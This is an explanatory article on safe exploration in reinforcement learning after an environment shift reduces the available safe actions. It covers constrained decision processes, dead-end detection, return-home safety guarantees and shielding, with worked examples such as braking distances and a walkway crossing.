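# Safe exploration in reinforcement learning when a changed environment leaves few safe actions

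## Reinforcement learning, safety constraints and environment shift

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, a program that makes decisions, learns from the results of its own actions without being given correct answers. It receives a numerical reward for its actions and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. Engineers have applied the method to games, robots and the cooling of data centres. Because the agent learns by trial and error, some of its actions will turn out badly, and in a physical system a bad action can wreck the machine or injure someone. Safe exploration is the study of how an agent can learn without such accidents.

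Much of that study assumes that the environment stays the same while the agent learns. But real environments change, as when roads freeze, loads get heavier, or somebody leaves a pallet in a corridor. Actions that used to be harmless may then do damage, and the agent may have only one or two acceptable options left. Trial and error is a poor way to find them because most trials now cause harm.

### The decision problem

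Researchers usually model the problem as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability $P(s'\mid s,a)$ of moving to state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$, and a reward function $r(s,a)$. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. For a warehouse robot, the state might include its position and speed, and the actions might be motor commands.

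A policy $\pi(a\mid s)$ is the rule by which the agent chooses an action, or a probability for each action, in each state. The value function measures how good it is to start in a state and follow a given policy from there:

$$V^{\pi}(s)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\,r(s_0,a_0)+\gamma\,r(s_1,a_1)+\gamma^{2}\,r(s_2,a_2)+\cdots\;\big|\;s_0=s\,\big]$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight. The agent seeks the policy with the highest value, but it does not know the transition probabilities and has to learn about them from experience. It therefore divides its effort between exploitation, choosing the action it currently believes best, and exploration, trying other actions to learn what they do.

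The simplest exploration rule is epsilon-greedy. With probability $1-\varepsilon$ the agent takes the action it believes best, and with probability $\varepsilon$ it picks one at random from all of them. Suppose $\varepsilon$ is 0.1 and one of four possible moves leads off a ledge. The random picks alone then send the agent over the ledge in one step out of forty, even after it has learned that the ledge is there. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) makes the general point that exploration methods that rely on random actions do not guarantee safety.

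### What safe exploration requires

Leike and colleagues define the safe exploration problem as building agents that respect safety constraints during the initial learning period as well as in normal operation. The learning period is harder because an agent that does not yet understand its environment cannot predict what its actions will do. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) states that an agent may perform poorly during learning but must remain safe in every episode.

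Many safe reinforcement learning algorithms aim for safety only once learning has converged. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish these from algorithms that also guarantee safety during training. Such a guarantee requires prior knowledge. As, Sukhija and colleagues (2025), in *ACTSAFE*, prove that their algorithm is safe in all episodes with high probability, but they assume a starting set of policies already known to be safe, obtained from a source such as a simulator or demonstrations. They regard safety without any such knowledge as unrealistic. After the environment changes, this knowledge may no longer be accurate.

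One way to state the safety constraint is to require that the agent be able to return home. In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) observe that most exploration theory assumes ergodicity, meaning that some policy leads from any state to any other. This assumption fails for a helicopter that can crash, because no policy returns it to flight afterward. They call a policy $\delta$-safe if, whenever someone recalls the agent, a return policy can bring it back to its home state with probability at least $\delta$. The agent must use a single return policy for all the dynamics it considers possible. In one of their examples, two worlds are equally likely, and the way home runs through a different state in each. Setting out is unsafe because the agent does not know which way to take, even though a way home exists in both worlds. An agent whose environment has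 just changed can easily be in this position.

Another formulation, which Leike and colleagues trace to 2008 work by Hans and others, sets a minimum reward. It needs no signal besides the reward, but the designer has to express harm and success on one scale.

The side-constraint formulation keeps safety separate from reward. In *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016) give each state and action a safety value, unknown at first, that must stay above a threshold at every step. Their agent infers the values of unvisited states from noisy measurements nearby, assuming that similar states are similarly safe. The method combines this constraint with a requirement that the agent can return, so the agent enters a new state only if the state clears the threshold, the agent can reach it safely, and a safe way back exists.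 They tested the method with a simulated rover on a terrain map that did not change.

### Average limits and step-by-step limits

The most common form of side constraint is the constrained Markov decision process. It adds a cost function $c(s,a)$ to the reward and caps the expected total cost of an episode of $H$ steps:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{H} r(s_t,a_t)\right]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{H} c(s_t,a_t)\right]\le d$$

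*ACTSAFE* gives the example of a navigating robot that incurs a cost of 1 for each collision. The limit $d$ then caps the expected number of collisions per episode. If $d$ is 0.1, a policy that collides once in every ten episodes satisfies the constraint. So does a policy that collides ten times in one episode out of a hundred and never in the other ninety-nine. The constraint adds up the costs within each episode and averages the totals over episodes, so episodes without collisions offset those with many.

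For some tasks, it is right to limit the total over an episode. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of an electric car whose total energy use must stay below its battery charge until it reaches a charging station; no single moment of high consumption matters. *FISAR* (2020) adds that when an agent is allowed a certain amount of violation in an episode, that allowance cannot practically be divided among individual moments in advance.

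A collision is final, however careful the robot was before. *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2023) also gives the example of a robot holding a glass, which it may release only over a stable surface. Because one error in such cases cannot be undone, the paper requires the cost of every transition to stay under its limit.

The chance constraint lies between the two and caps the probability that an episode contains any unsafe state. Wachi and colleagues show that this probability is never greater than the expected number of unsafe states in the episode. An average limit of one unsafe state per thousand episodes therefore also keeps the chance of an unsafe state in an episode to at most one in a thousand. So average limits can be useful if the designer sets them low enough. But an agent needs thousands of episodes to check such a low rate from experience, and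 after a shift its earlier episodes no longer count.

A limit at every step does not always mean that violations never happen. Zuo, Stradi and colleagues (2026), in *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints*, apply a threshold $\tau$ to the mean cost of each decision, yet allow their agent to break it while learning and bound the accumulated excess:

$$\sum_{\text{episodes}}\;\sum_{t=1}^{H}\max\{c_t(s_t,a_t)-\tau,\;0\}$$

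If the threshold is 0.2 and three steps have costs of 0, 0 and 0.6, the average cost is exactly 0.2, so a limit on the average is met. The step-wise measure gives a violation of 0.4, because low-cost steps cannot offset a high-cost one. Stricter limits generally involve a trade-off, and Wachi and colleagues note that formulations requiring safety with certainty are usually safer but earn less reward.

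### The safe action set

It is not enough to look at the immediate cost of an action, since a free action can lead to a place where every option is harmful. Zuo and colleagues deal with this by working backwards from the end of the episode. At the last step an action is safe if its cost is within the limit. At each earlier step $t$, the safe action set of a state is

$$\mathcal{A}_{\text{safe},t}(s)=\left\{a:\;c_t(s,a)\le\tau\ \text{ and every } s' \text{ with } P_t(s'\mid s,a)>0 \text{ is safe at step } t+1\right\}$$

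and a state is safe if its set contains at least one action. Some sets come out empty. A state with an empty set is a dead end even if nothing has gone wrong there yet, and every action that might lead into it drops out of the sets one step earlier.

Under this definition, an action is unsafe if it has even a one-in-a-million chance of a bad outcome. Where some risk always remains, the definition has to use a stated probability instead of certainty, and the safety of an action then depends on what the agent does next. Moldovan and Abbeel give a small example in which the same first action begins both a policy that is safe at a level of 0.8 and a policy that ends in an inescapable state. From here on, an action is therefore safe if *some* policy can still keep the agent out of harm afterwards, with certainty or with a stated probability. The safe action set contains all such actions in a given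 state.

The safe set is a property of the environment, and the agent works with an estimate of it. In a fixed environment, the estimate can safely grow without ever shrinking. Turchetta and colleagues' algorithm never shrinks the set of states it classifies as meeting the safety threshold between rounds, and in *ACTSAFE* each new safe set of policies contains the previous one. Neither algorithm has a step for removing a state or policy that a later change in the environment has made dangerous.

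### How a shift removes safe actions

An environment shift is a difference in layout, dynamics or observations between the conditions in which the agent learned and those in which it now acts. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) classifies shifts by what changes and when. The change may affect the starting states, the observations, the way the system carries out the policy, the transition dynamics or the reward, and it may occur between training and deployment, during operation, or both. In the paper's grid experiments, the ranking of three standard learning algorithms varied with the component that changed, so success under one kind of shift is weak evidence of success under another. The experiments measured performance and recovery under these shifts, but not how many safe actions remained.

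A changed layout removes safe actions in particular parts of the environment. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes two cases on a small grid. In one, the agent trains on an open grid and then meets obstacles in four cells across its learned route. In the other, a gate that was open in training stays shut until the third time step. Moves into the blocked cells are no longer safe. If those cells were the only way out of an area, moves into that area may also become unsafe, several steps before the obstacle. A changed layout can also change which actions are safe without reducing their number, as in the lava-lake test by Leike and colleagues, where the bridge shifts by one cell.

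Changed dynamics affect more states at once, and the map may look the same as before. Consider a car travelling at 20 metres per second towards a barrier 50 metres away. Its stopping distance is $v^2/(2\mu g)$, where $\mu$ is the friction between tyre and road and $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. On dry tarmac, with $\mu$ at 0.8, the car needs about 25 metres, so the driver can brake now or carry on for another second and then brake. With $\mu$ at 0.42 it needs 48.5 metres, and full braking at once is nearly the only safe action left. With $\mu$ at 0.2 it needs 102 metres, and no safe action is left unless the car can steer round the barrier. Extra mass has a similar effect. If a machine's braking force is fixed, doubling its mass doubles its stopping distance. Slipping adds possible outcomes to each action. If a robot on a wet floor sometimes slides sideways, "forward" is no longer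 certain to be safe in any cell beside a drop.

When an agent's observations change, the same actions remain safe, but the agent can no longer tell which they are. If a robot's fogged camera cannot show whether a drop is on the left or the right, there is a safe turn in each case, but no turn is safe in both. To be certain of acting safely, the robot needs an action that is safe in every state consistent with what it observes, and there may be none. There is little evidence on this kind of shift. None of the studies that Wibowo and colleagues selected for comparison tested a changed observation mechanism.

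The constraint can also change, for example when a speed limit is lowered. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints* (2026) includes safety costs among the things that may vary over time. *Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) criticises most existing methods for fixing the constraint at design time and assuming that it remains valid.

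The speed of a change matters as well as its kind. When the environment changes gradually, each new observation can correct the agent's estimates a little, and a safety margin can absorb the remaining error. After a sudden change, the agent makes its first decision using only outdated estimates. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (2026) focuses on abrupt, substantial changes, which it treats as the harder case. According to *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026), methods for constrained Markov decision processes typically assume a stationary or slowly varying environment, and existing work generally lacks a criterion for when the environment changes too fast for an agent to adapt safely. Slow change can also leave the agent without a safe action. In the braking example, friction may decline smoothly from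 0.42 to 0.40, and the last safe action disappears somewhere in that interval.

### Three meanings of "few"

"Few safe actions" can refer to a count, a probability or a volume, and a shift in the environment can reduce one of these without reducing the others. The count is the number of safe actions in a given state. If only one of ten actions is safe, the count is low, but a policy that chooses that action 99 times in 100 will rarely take an unsafe action.

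The probability that the current policy takes a safe action in state $s$ is $\sum_{a\in\mathcal{A}_{\text{safe}}(s)}\pi(a\mid s)$. It can be very small even when many actions are safe. Suppose that nine out of ten actions remain safe after a shift, but the policy still chooses the unsafe one 95 per cent of the time because it was the best action in training. The agent then takes a safe action only 5 per cent of the time.

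Counting safe actions doesn't work for continuous actions such as steering angles or motor torques, because even a narrow safe range contains infinitely many values. A more useful measure is the share of the action space that is safe, which falls quickly as the number of controls grows. If the safe torque range for each of a robot arm's seven joints is one twentieth of the full range, independently of the other joints, the safe region fills less than one billionth of the action space. An agent that samples torques uniformly at random will almost never choose a safe action, while a policy already centred on the safe region may stay inside it at nearly every step.

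## Why fewer safe actions make exploration and exploitation dangerous

The harm from having fewer safe actions depends on whether the agent's preferred action is still safe. In an invented example, an agent has to cross a walkway in ten steps, choosing from four actions at each step. Before the environment changes, three of the actions are safe and one sends the agent over the edge. After the change, only one is safe. The agent follows the epsilon-greedy rule and picks an action at random 5 per cent of the time ($\varepsilon=0.05$).

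Suppose the action the agent believes best is safe both before and after the change. Then only a random pick can be fatal, and an agent that never explored would cross every time. Before the change, one random pick in four is fatal, so the risk is $0.05\times\tfrac14=0.0125$ per step and the agent crosses with probability $0.9875^{10}$, or about 88 per cent. After the change, three in four are fatal, so the risk per step triples to 0.0375 and the probability of crossing falls to $0.9625^{10}$, or about 68 per cent.

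If the action the agent believes best has become unsafe, the agent falls whenever it exploits. It survives a step only if it explores and picks the one safe action, which happens with probability $0.05\times\tfrac14=0.0125$. Its chance of completing all ten steps is less than one in ten quintillion. An agent choosing uniformly at random would be twenty times as likely to survive each step. Setting $\varepsilon$ to zero guaranteed success on the first crossing, but now it would make the agent fall on the first step.

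If the policy is outdated at only one of the ten steps, so that its preferred action there is unsafe, the chance of crossing is $0.9625^{9}\times0.0125$, which is under 1 per cent. Exploiting an outdated policy can therefore be far more dangerous than exploring, and an agent cannot protect itself after a shift just by exploring less.

### Guessing when mistakes are fatal

An agent that no longer relies on its old policy must guess if it has no other basis for choosing actions. If only one of four actions is safe at each of three successive states, an agent guessing uniformly at random survives all three with probability $(\tfrac14)^3 = \tfrac{1}{64}$.

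The same problem is easy in a simulator, where the program can restart the agent after each fall. If the agent remembers which actions failed, it finds the safe one after at most nine falls, and after four or five on average. A physical robot may not survive its first fall, so it may never get to apply what it learned.

In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) call the general form of this difficulty the "Heaven or Hell" problem. One action leads to high reward forever, another leads to low reward forever, and the agent has no way to tell them apart. The agent cannot safely try or ignore an untried action, since it might be either one. Without further assumptions, no algorithm can guarantee high reward. Most learning theory rules the problem out by assuming ergodicity or periodic resets. Some theory compares the agent only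 with the best possible performance from its current state. Plaut and colleagues point out that an agent already in Hell counts as a success by this standard, because all its remaining actions are equally bad.

An asymptotically optimal agent eventually performs as well as possible from wherever it finds itself, in any environment that a computer could simulate. To achieve this, it has to try everything infinitely often. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) prove in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that such an agent ends up, with probability 1, either destroyed or "incapacitated", meaning that it can no longer reach any situation in which it could be destroyed. The proof assumes that no course of action in the true environment brings near-maximal reward forever.

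The theorem describes the limit of infinite time, so it gives no estimate of how soon destruction occurs. It also covers only agents that cannot rule out any computable environment in advance. The designers of a warehouse robot can rule some out because they know a good deal about floors, walls and motors, and the robot does not have to test the possibilities they exclude.

### Knowledge that can replace guessing

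The most direct way for an agent to identify a fatal action without trying it is to use a model that predicts the results of actions. A car's controller can use the stopping-distance formula and a value for friction to reject a manoeuvre that leaves too little room to stop, even if it has never crashed. When the road freezes, the formula still holds but the friction value is too high, so the controller will approve manoeuvres that it should reject.

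An agent can also assume smoothness, meaning that similar states behave similarly. The rover algorithm of Turchetta and colleagues relies on this. It considers the states it already believes are safe and whose measurement could enlarge the safe set, and visits the one it is least certain about. *Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies* (2020) uses analogies between state-action pairs, and illustrates the problem with Philippe Petit's 1974 tightrope walk between two tall buildings. A walker can learn on a low rope because a step there resembles a step on the high one.

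Pecqueux-Guézénec, Doncieux and Perrin-Gilbert (2025), in *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed*, assume that the dynamics are the same everywhere in space, so that a safety policy trained in one area also works in another. They tested this in simulation on a pole-balancing cart and a drone. A local change breaks the assumption, for example when two floor tiles look identical but only one is wet.

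Reversible tests give the agent new information at low risk. Moldovan and Abbeel describe a novice pilot who lifts a model helicopter just off the ground and puts it straight back down, and a driver who practises on snow in a wide open space. Such tests are most useful in a changed environment because they measure present conditions. An agent that brakes a car briefly at walking pace can detect ice before it needs to stop from 20 metres per second. But this works only if the agent meets the new conditions where a harmless test is still possible.

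A safe baseline gives the agent an acceptable action without requiring it to predict what the alternatives would do. The simplest baseline is to do nothing. In *A Safe Exploration Strategy for Model-free Task Adaptation in Safety-constrained Grid Environments*, Entezami, Sahebdel and Gupta (2024) have their agent wait outside the path of a moving obstacle until it has passed. Waiting works on their grids, but Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues note that even zero actions lead to failure in the two environments they use. A shift can make doing nothing unsafe where it used to be safe. For example, a robot that could safely stand still on a dry ramp may slide off when the ramp ices over.

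Finally, a human can tell the agent what to do. In Plaut and colleagues' method, a mentor demonstrates an action when the agent meets a state unlike any it has seen. They prove that the agent's average shortfall in reward relative to the mentor and how often it asks for help both approach zero over time, even when some errors are irreversible. They assume that the transition function is fixed and that the mentor's answers carry over to similar states. After a change in dynamics, a state can look familiar even though the mentor's stored answer is out of date, and the agent then does not ask for help.

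### Dead ends and recoverability

Whatever knowledge the agent uses must cover more than the next step. In the braking example, the car is travelling at 20 metres per second towards a barrier 50 metres away, with a friction coefficient of 0.42. If the driver coasts for one second before braking, nothing bad happens during that second, but the car then has 30 metres left and needs 48.5 to stop. Even under full braking, it hits the barrier almost two seconds later at about 12 metres per second.

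During those last two seconds the car is in a dead end, because no policy can avoid the crash. In *Dead-ends and Secure Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, Fatemi, Sharma and colleagues (2019) study tasks with many dead ends and rewards far from the starting point, a combination they call the bridge effect. The walkway after the shift is such a task. An agent moving at random has a three in four chance of falling at each step, so it gets across about once in a million attempts.

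Dead ends are hard to learn about because the agent may get no signal when it enters one. *Secure Exploration For Reinforcement Learning* (Van Seijen and Fatemi Booshehri, 2020), a patent application by two of the same researchers, adds that the agent may keep acting for an unknown and random number of steps before the failure. This makes it difficult to identify the action at fault. In the car example, the last action before the collision was hard braking, which was correct by then, and the mistake was the earlier coasting.

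A state is recoverable if the agent knows a manoeuvre or policy that can still bring it back to a safe state. This is stricter than not being in a dead end. The car is not in a dead end if an expert could steer it round the barrier, but it cannot recover if its controller can only brake in a straight line.

How dangerous a state appears depends on which policy is expected to act from it. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery*, give the example of a beginner who drives off narrow roads several times and concludes that narrow roads are very dangerous. More states count as unsafe if the beginner is expected to keep driving than if an expert can take over. Entezami and colleagues estimated danger from their exploring agent's own behaviour. They labelled a state as dangerous if the agent had gone from it into a collision within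 two steps, although a better policy might have escaped from some of those states. They then trained a classifier on these labels and used it on three new, larger grids with blocked cells. The new grids had different layouts but similar dynamics, and the researchers measured collisions and learning rather than how many safe actions remained.

A shift in the environment can leave an agent unable to recover even where escape is still possible. The manoeuvre it knows may stop working, while one it has never learned would still succeed. Backup manoeuvres and recovery policies therefore need checking after a shift, even if the shift has created no dead ends.

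### Finding the states from which safety can be kept

A program can find dead ends without entering them if it works backwards from the failures. Zuo and colleagues start from the last step of an episode. For a task with no fixed end, the program repeats the calculation until nothing changes. Let $F$ be the set of failure states. Start with every other state, $K_0=\mathcal{S}\setminus F$, and in each round keep only

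$$K_{n+1}=\left\{s\in K_n:\ \text{some action } a \text{ leads only to states in } K_n\right\}$$

An action leads only to states in $K_n$ if $P(s'\mid s,a)$ is zero for every $s'$ outside $K_n$. Each round removes the states in which every action might lead outside $K_n$. If there are finitely many states, the process stops after finitely many rounds. The remaining set $K$ contains the states from which the agent can avoid failure forever, and an action is safe in a state of $K$ if all its possible outcomes lie in $K$.

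An invented example of a robot approaching a wall illustrates the recursion. In each step, the robot moves forward by as many cells as its speed, then either keeps that speed or brakes. Before the shift, it can lower its speed by one or two. If it starts with 8 free cells ahead and a speed of 4, its first move leaves 4 free cells, and it can then continue at speed 4, 3 or 2. Speed 4 leads to a crash, but the robot can still stop in time from speed 3 or 2, so two of its three actions are safe.

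Then the robot picks up a heavy load and can lower its speed by only one per step. The recursion now removes states as follows:

| Round | State removed | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 free cell, speed 2 | The next move hits the wall |
| 2 | 4 free cells, speed 3 | The robot will have 1 free cell left and a speed of at least 2 |
| 3 | 8 free cells, speed 4 | The robot will have 4 free cells left and a speed of at least 3 |

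The state that had two safe actions now has none, three moves before the collision. With 10 free cells, the robot could still have stopped, but only by braking at every step. The recursion reflects this change only if someone updates the braking figure. Otherwise it returns the old safe set, and a shield that uses this set to block unsafe actions would let the robot keep driving.

Where some risk always remains, a version with probabilities calculates $W_n(s)$, the highest chance of avoiding failure for the next $n$ steps:

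$$W_{n+1}(s)=\max_a\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,W_n(s')$$

Here $W_0$ is 1 for every state outside $F$, and $W_n$ is always 0 inside it. The designer sets a level $\delta$, and an action is safe at that level if its sum is at least $\delta$. Both versions require the transition probabilities, which a learning agent does not have.

### Keeping the ability to return

Moldovan and Abbeel deal with unknown dynamics by giving the agent a belief $\beta$, a probability distribution over all the transition probabilities $P$ that it considers possible. An exploration policy $\pi_o$ is then $\delta$-safe if there is a return policy $\pi_r$ such that

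$$\mathbb{E}_{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}^{P}_{s_0,\pi_o}\!\left[\mathbb{E}^{P}_{S_T,\pi_r}\!\left[B_{s_0}\right]\right]\ge\delta$$

Here $s_0$ is home, and $S_T$ is the agent's state when someone recalls it at a random time $T$. The variable $B_{s_0}$ is 1 if the agent reaches home again and 0 otherwise. The formula averages $B_{s_0}$ over the possible journeys and the possible worlds in the belief, so the left side is the overall probability of getting back.

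Averaging the possible worlds and then planning in the average one gives wrong answers. Suppose a gate on the way home is either permanently open or permanently locked, with equal probability. In the averaged world, each attempt to open the gate has a 50% chance of working, so an agent that keeps trying always gets through eventually. In reality, the agent gets home only if the gate is the open one, however many times it tries.

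The correct condition is hard to compute. Moldovan and Abbeel prove that deciding whether any $\delta$-safe policy exists is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large case in reasonable time. They therefore plan in the averaged world after all, but subtract a penalty for uncertainty:

$$\sigma(s,a)=\sum_{s'}\mathbb{E}_{\beta}\!\left[\min\!\left(0,\;P(s'\mid s,a)-\mathbb{E}_{\beta}[P(s'\mid s,a)]\right)\right]$$

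If a move either always works or never works, and the agent believes it works with probability $p$, the penalty is $-2p(1-p)$. It is largest at $p=0.5$, as with the gate, and zero when the agent is certain either way. The algorithm first finds the best return policy, then the best exploration policy that keeps the penalised chance of return above $\delta$. Any policy that passes this test is $\delta$-safe under the agent's belief, but the test also rejects some safe policies. In one grid example, the test overestimated the risk by a factor of two.

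The paper tested its method on a simulated Mars rover that could go down steep slopes but climb only gentle ones. Without a safety constraint, the rover soon got stuck in a crater and reduced the uncertainty in its terrain map by 3,214 on the paper's entropy measure. With the constraint set at $\delta=0.98$, it reduced the uncertainty by 7,680. The constraint improved exploration here because a stuck rover learns nothing more. Planning in the averaged world without the penalty did as badly as having no constraint. The terrain stayed the same throughout, so the experiment doesn't show how the method handles a changed environment.

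The guarantee assumes that the agent's belief is a fair description of the possible worlds and that the true dynamics stay fixed. A shift breaks the second assumption, which also makes the belief wrong. Suppose an agent has crossed a bridge 100 times without trouble. If it began by treating all success rates as equally likely, it now estimates its chance of crossing safely at $101/102$, or 99 per cent. If a flood then weakens the bridge, the estimate stays the same. Even if the agent watched another robot fall through, its estimate would drop only to $101/103$, or 98 per cent, because the calculation treats crossings before and after the flood as evidence about the same bridge.

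A belief that gave more weight to sudden changes would update faster, and the formula would still apply. But the change may also have made the home state unsafe. If it happens while the agent is away from home, there may be no return policy that reaches the level $\delta$. The agent can then at best follow the policy with the highest chance of returning.

### Capping the probability of risky actions

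Fatemi and colleagues do not require a way home. They limit how often the agent may take an action, according to the chance that it leads to a dead end. In a later paper that extends the idea to hospital treatment, Fatemi, Killian and colleagues (2021), in *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments*, state the condition in a general form. Let $P_D(s,a)$ be the probability that action $a$ leads to a dead end and $F_D(s,a)$ the probability that it causes immediate failure. For any $\lambda$ between 0 and 1,

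$$P_D(s,a)+F_D(s,a)\ge\lambda\quad\Longrightarrow\quad\pi(a\mid s)\le 1-\lambda$$

If an action has an 80 per cent chance of ending in one of these ways, the agent may choose it at most 20 per cent of the time.

The agent does not know $P_D$, since nothing tells it which states are dead ends. It learns a second value function instead, with a reward of $-1$ for entering a failure state, 0 for everything else, and no discounting:

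$$Q_D^*(s,a)=\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\left[r_D(s,a,s')+\max_{a'}Q_D^*(s',a')\right]$$

With the sign reversed, this value is the lowest probability of eventual failure after action $a$, assuming the best possible choices afterwards. It includes $P_D$, $F_D$ and the chance of failing later through bad luck, so it is never smaller than $P_D+F_D$. The cap

$$\pi(a\mid s)\le 1+Q_D^*(s,a)$$

therefore meets the condition for every $\lambda$ at once. The agent can estimate $Q_D^*$ from its own experience by ordinary Q-learning, without a model.

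The patent application by Van Seijen and Fatemi Booshehri describes a random explorer that chooses each action with probability proportional to $1+Q_D$. All the $Q_D$ estimates start at 0, which they call a "presumption of innocence", so every action is equally likely at first. If all the estimates in a state reach $-1$, the explorer again chooses uniformly.

With correct values, the agent always takes the safe action on the changed walkway, because that action has a cap of 1 and the three unsafe ones have a cap of 0. But an agent starting fresh has to fall to learn those values. The 2019 experiments included the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which a player can begin again after dying. The cap makes such training more efficient because the agent spends less time in dead ends, but it does not protect a physical robot during its first attempts.

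Even with correct values, the cap limits risk without removing it. In a state with one harmless action and three that each have a 50 per cent chance of leading to a dead end, the proportional rule gives the harmless action a probability of 40 per cent and each of the others 20 per cent. The agent then has a 30 per cent chance of entering a dead end, compared with 37.5 per cent if it chose uniformly. When no action is harmless, the caps may be impossible to satisfy. If all four actions have a 90 per cent risk, each is capped at 10 per cent, so their probabilities can add up to at most 40 per cent, when a policy's probabilities must add up to 100 per cent.

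Fatemi and colleagues avoided fatal trials by estimating the values from existing records of intensive-care patients with sepsis. They concluded that 12 per cent of the treatments given to terminally ill patients had reduced their chances of survival. This approach works where someone has already recorded many failures under conditions that still apply. They also warn that neural networks tend to overestimate values. For $Q_D$ that means underestimating the danger, so the method will miss some dead ends.

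The proof that the estimates become correct assumes that the numbers of states and actions are finite, that the transition probabilities do not change, that the agent recognises a failure when it happens, and that it repeatedly visits every state outside the dead ends. A shift changes the transition probabilities, though the agent can still recognise a failure. On the walkway, caps from before the change still allow the agent to take the newly unsafe actions without limit. If the formerly unsafe action is now the only safe one, its cap is still 0. The agent never tries that action, and so never corrects its estimate, unless the agent can survive enough falls from the other three actions for their estimates to reach $-1$ too.

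## Shields and what they do when no action is safe enough

A shield is a component that blocks or replaces unsafe actions before the agent executes them. A designer can build one before the agent takes its first step, but needs at least a rough model of when each action is unsafe. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) adapted the idea from formal methods, the branch of computer science that proves that systems meet their specifications.

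### Building a shield

The designer begins with a safety specification, a statement of what must never happen. In one example by Alshiekh and colleagues, an agent opens and closes the valve that fills a 100-litre hot-water tank. The tank must neither overflow nor run dry, and the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds to limit wear.

The designer then models the dynamics that matter for safety. Between 0 and 1 litre flows out of the tank each second, and an open valve lets in between 1 and 2 litres. The model contains no probabilities and leaves out the heater's energy use, which the agent has to learn.

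A program treats this model as a game against an opponent who always picks the worst flow the model permits. It works backwards from the forbidden water levels, like the recursion in the previous section, and finds the states from which the valve controller can avoid those levels forever. The shield allows an action only if it leads to one of these states whatever flow the opponent picks. It forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres. Three seconds of inflow can add 6 litres, so opening the valve at 93 litres brings the level to 99 at most, while opening it at 94 could bring it to 100. The program computed this shield in less than a second.

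A shield of this kind tolerates no risk at all, and in some tasks no policy can meet that standard, as Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2020) point out in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*. They use a model with probabilities instead. For each action, the program calculates the best achievable probability of staying safe:

$$q_h(s,a)=\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,W_{h-1}(s')$$

Here $W_{h-1}(s')$, defined in the previous section, is the highest chance of avoiding failure for $h-1$ steps from state $s'$, and $h$ is the horizon. The shield compares $q_h$ with a threshold and lists the actions that pass.

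Jansen and colleagues tested their shield on the video game *Pac-Man*, in which the player collects dots in a maze while being chased by ghosts. They used small mazes to learn how the ghosts move, then combined this with the map of each test maze. Leaving out the dots, which affect the score but not the danger, reduced one maze from about $10^{50}$ states to $10^{12}$. Even so, they limited the shield to looking ten steps ahead. In the smallest maze, which had one ghost, the shield raised the share of games won during training from 4 to 84 per cent. In the largest, with four ghosts, the win rate was zero with or without the shield, because ten steps was not far enough ahead to stop the ghosts from surrounding the player.

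A short horizon can also leave a danger completely undetected. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) gave an agent a choice between two 100-step roads. One was safe, and the other gave a higher reward but carried a risk of slipping into an unsafe state. With a horizon of 75 steps or fewer, the agent took the risky road and 40.1 per cent of its episodes were unsafe. With a horizon of 100, it took the safe road and no episodes were unsafe.

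### Filtering before the choice and correcting afterwards

Alshiekh and colleagues describe two places to put a shield. A preemptive shield gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from. A post-posed shield lets the agent choose freely and replaces the choice only if it is unsafe. The agent can also rank several actions, and the shield then executes the highest-ranked safe one.

A post-posed shield works with a trained policy, and the agent needs no information about the shield. This could be useful after the environment changes, because a designer can attach a new shield to an old policy without retraining it.

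A filter is easy to turn into a corrector. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) does this by removing the unsafe actions and rescaling the policy's remaining probabilities. Suppose that after a shift a policy still gives 95 per cent probability to an action that has become unsafe, and 4 and 1 per cent to two safe ones. Rescaling gives the safe actions 80 and 20 per cent. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen, 2026) instead divides the blocked probability equally among the allowed actions, which gives 51.5 and 48.5 per cent in this example.

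### Absolute and relative thresholds

Let $v(s,a)=1-q_h(s,a)$ be the lowest achievable risk after an action. An absolute threshold allows an action if this risk is at most a fixed limit $\lambda$:

$$v(s,a)\le\lambda$$

Jansen and colleagues mainly use a relative threshold, which compares each action with the least risky one available:

$$\delta\,v(s,a)\le\min_{a'}v(s,a')$$

In this formula, $\delta$ is a strictness setting between 0 and 1, unrelated to the safety level $\delta$ of Moldovan and Abbeel. When $\delta$ is 1, the shield allows only the least risky actions, and when it is 0, the shield allows every action. The designer can change the setting while the agent is running.

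The relative rule always allows at least one action. For the least risky action, the two sides of the formula are $\delta\min v$ and $\min v$, and $\delta$ is at most 1, so the rule allows that action even if its risk is very high. The table shows which of four actions each rule allows as the situation gets worse.

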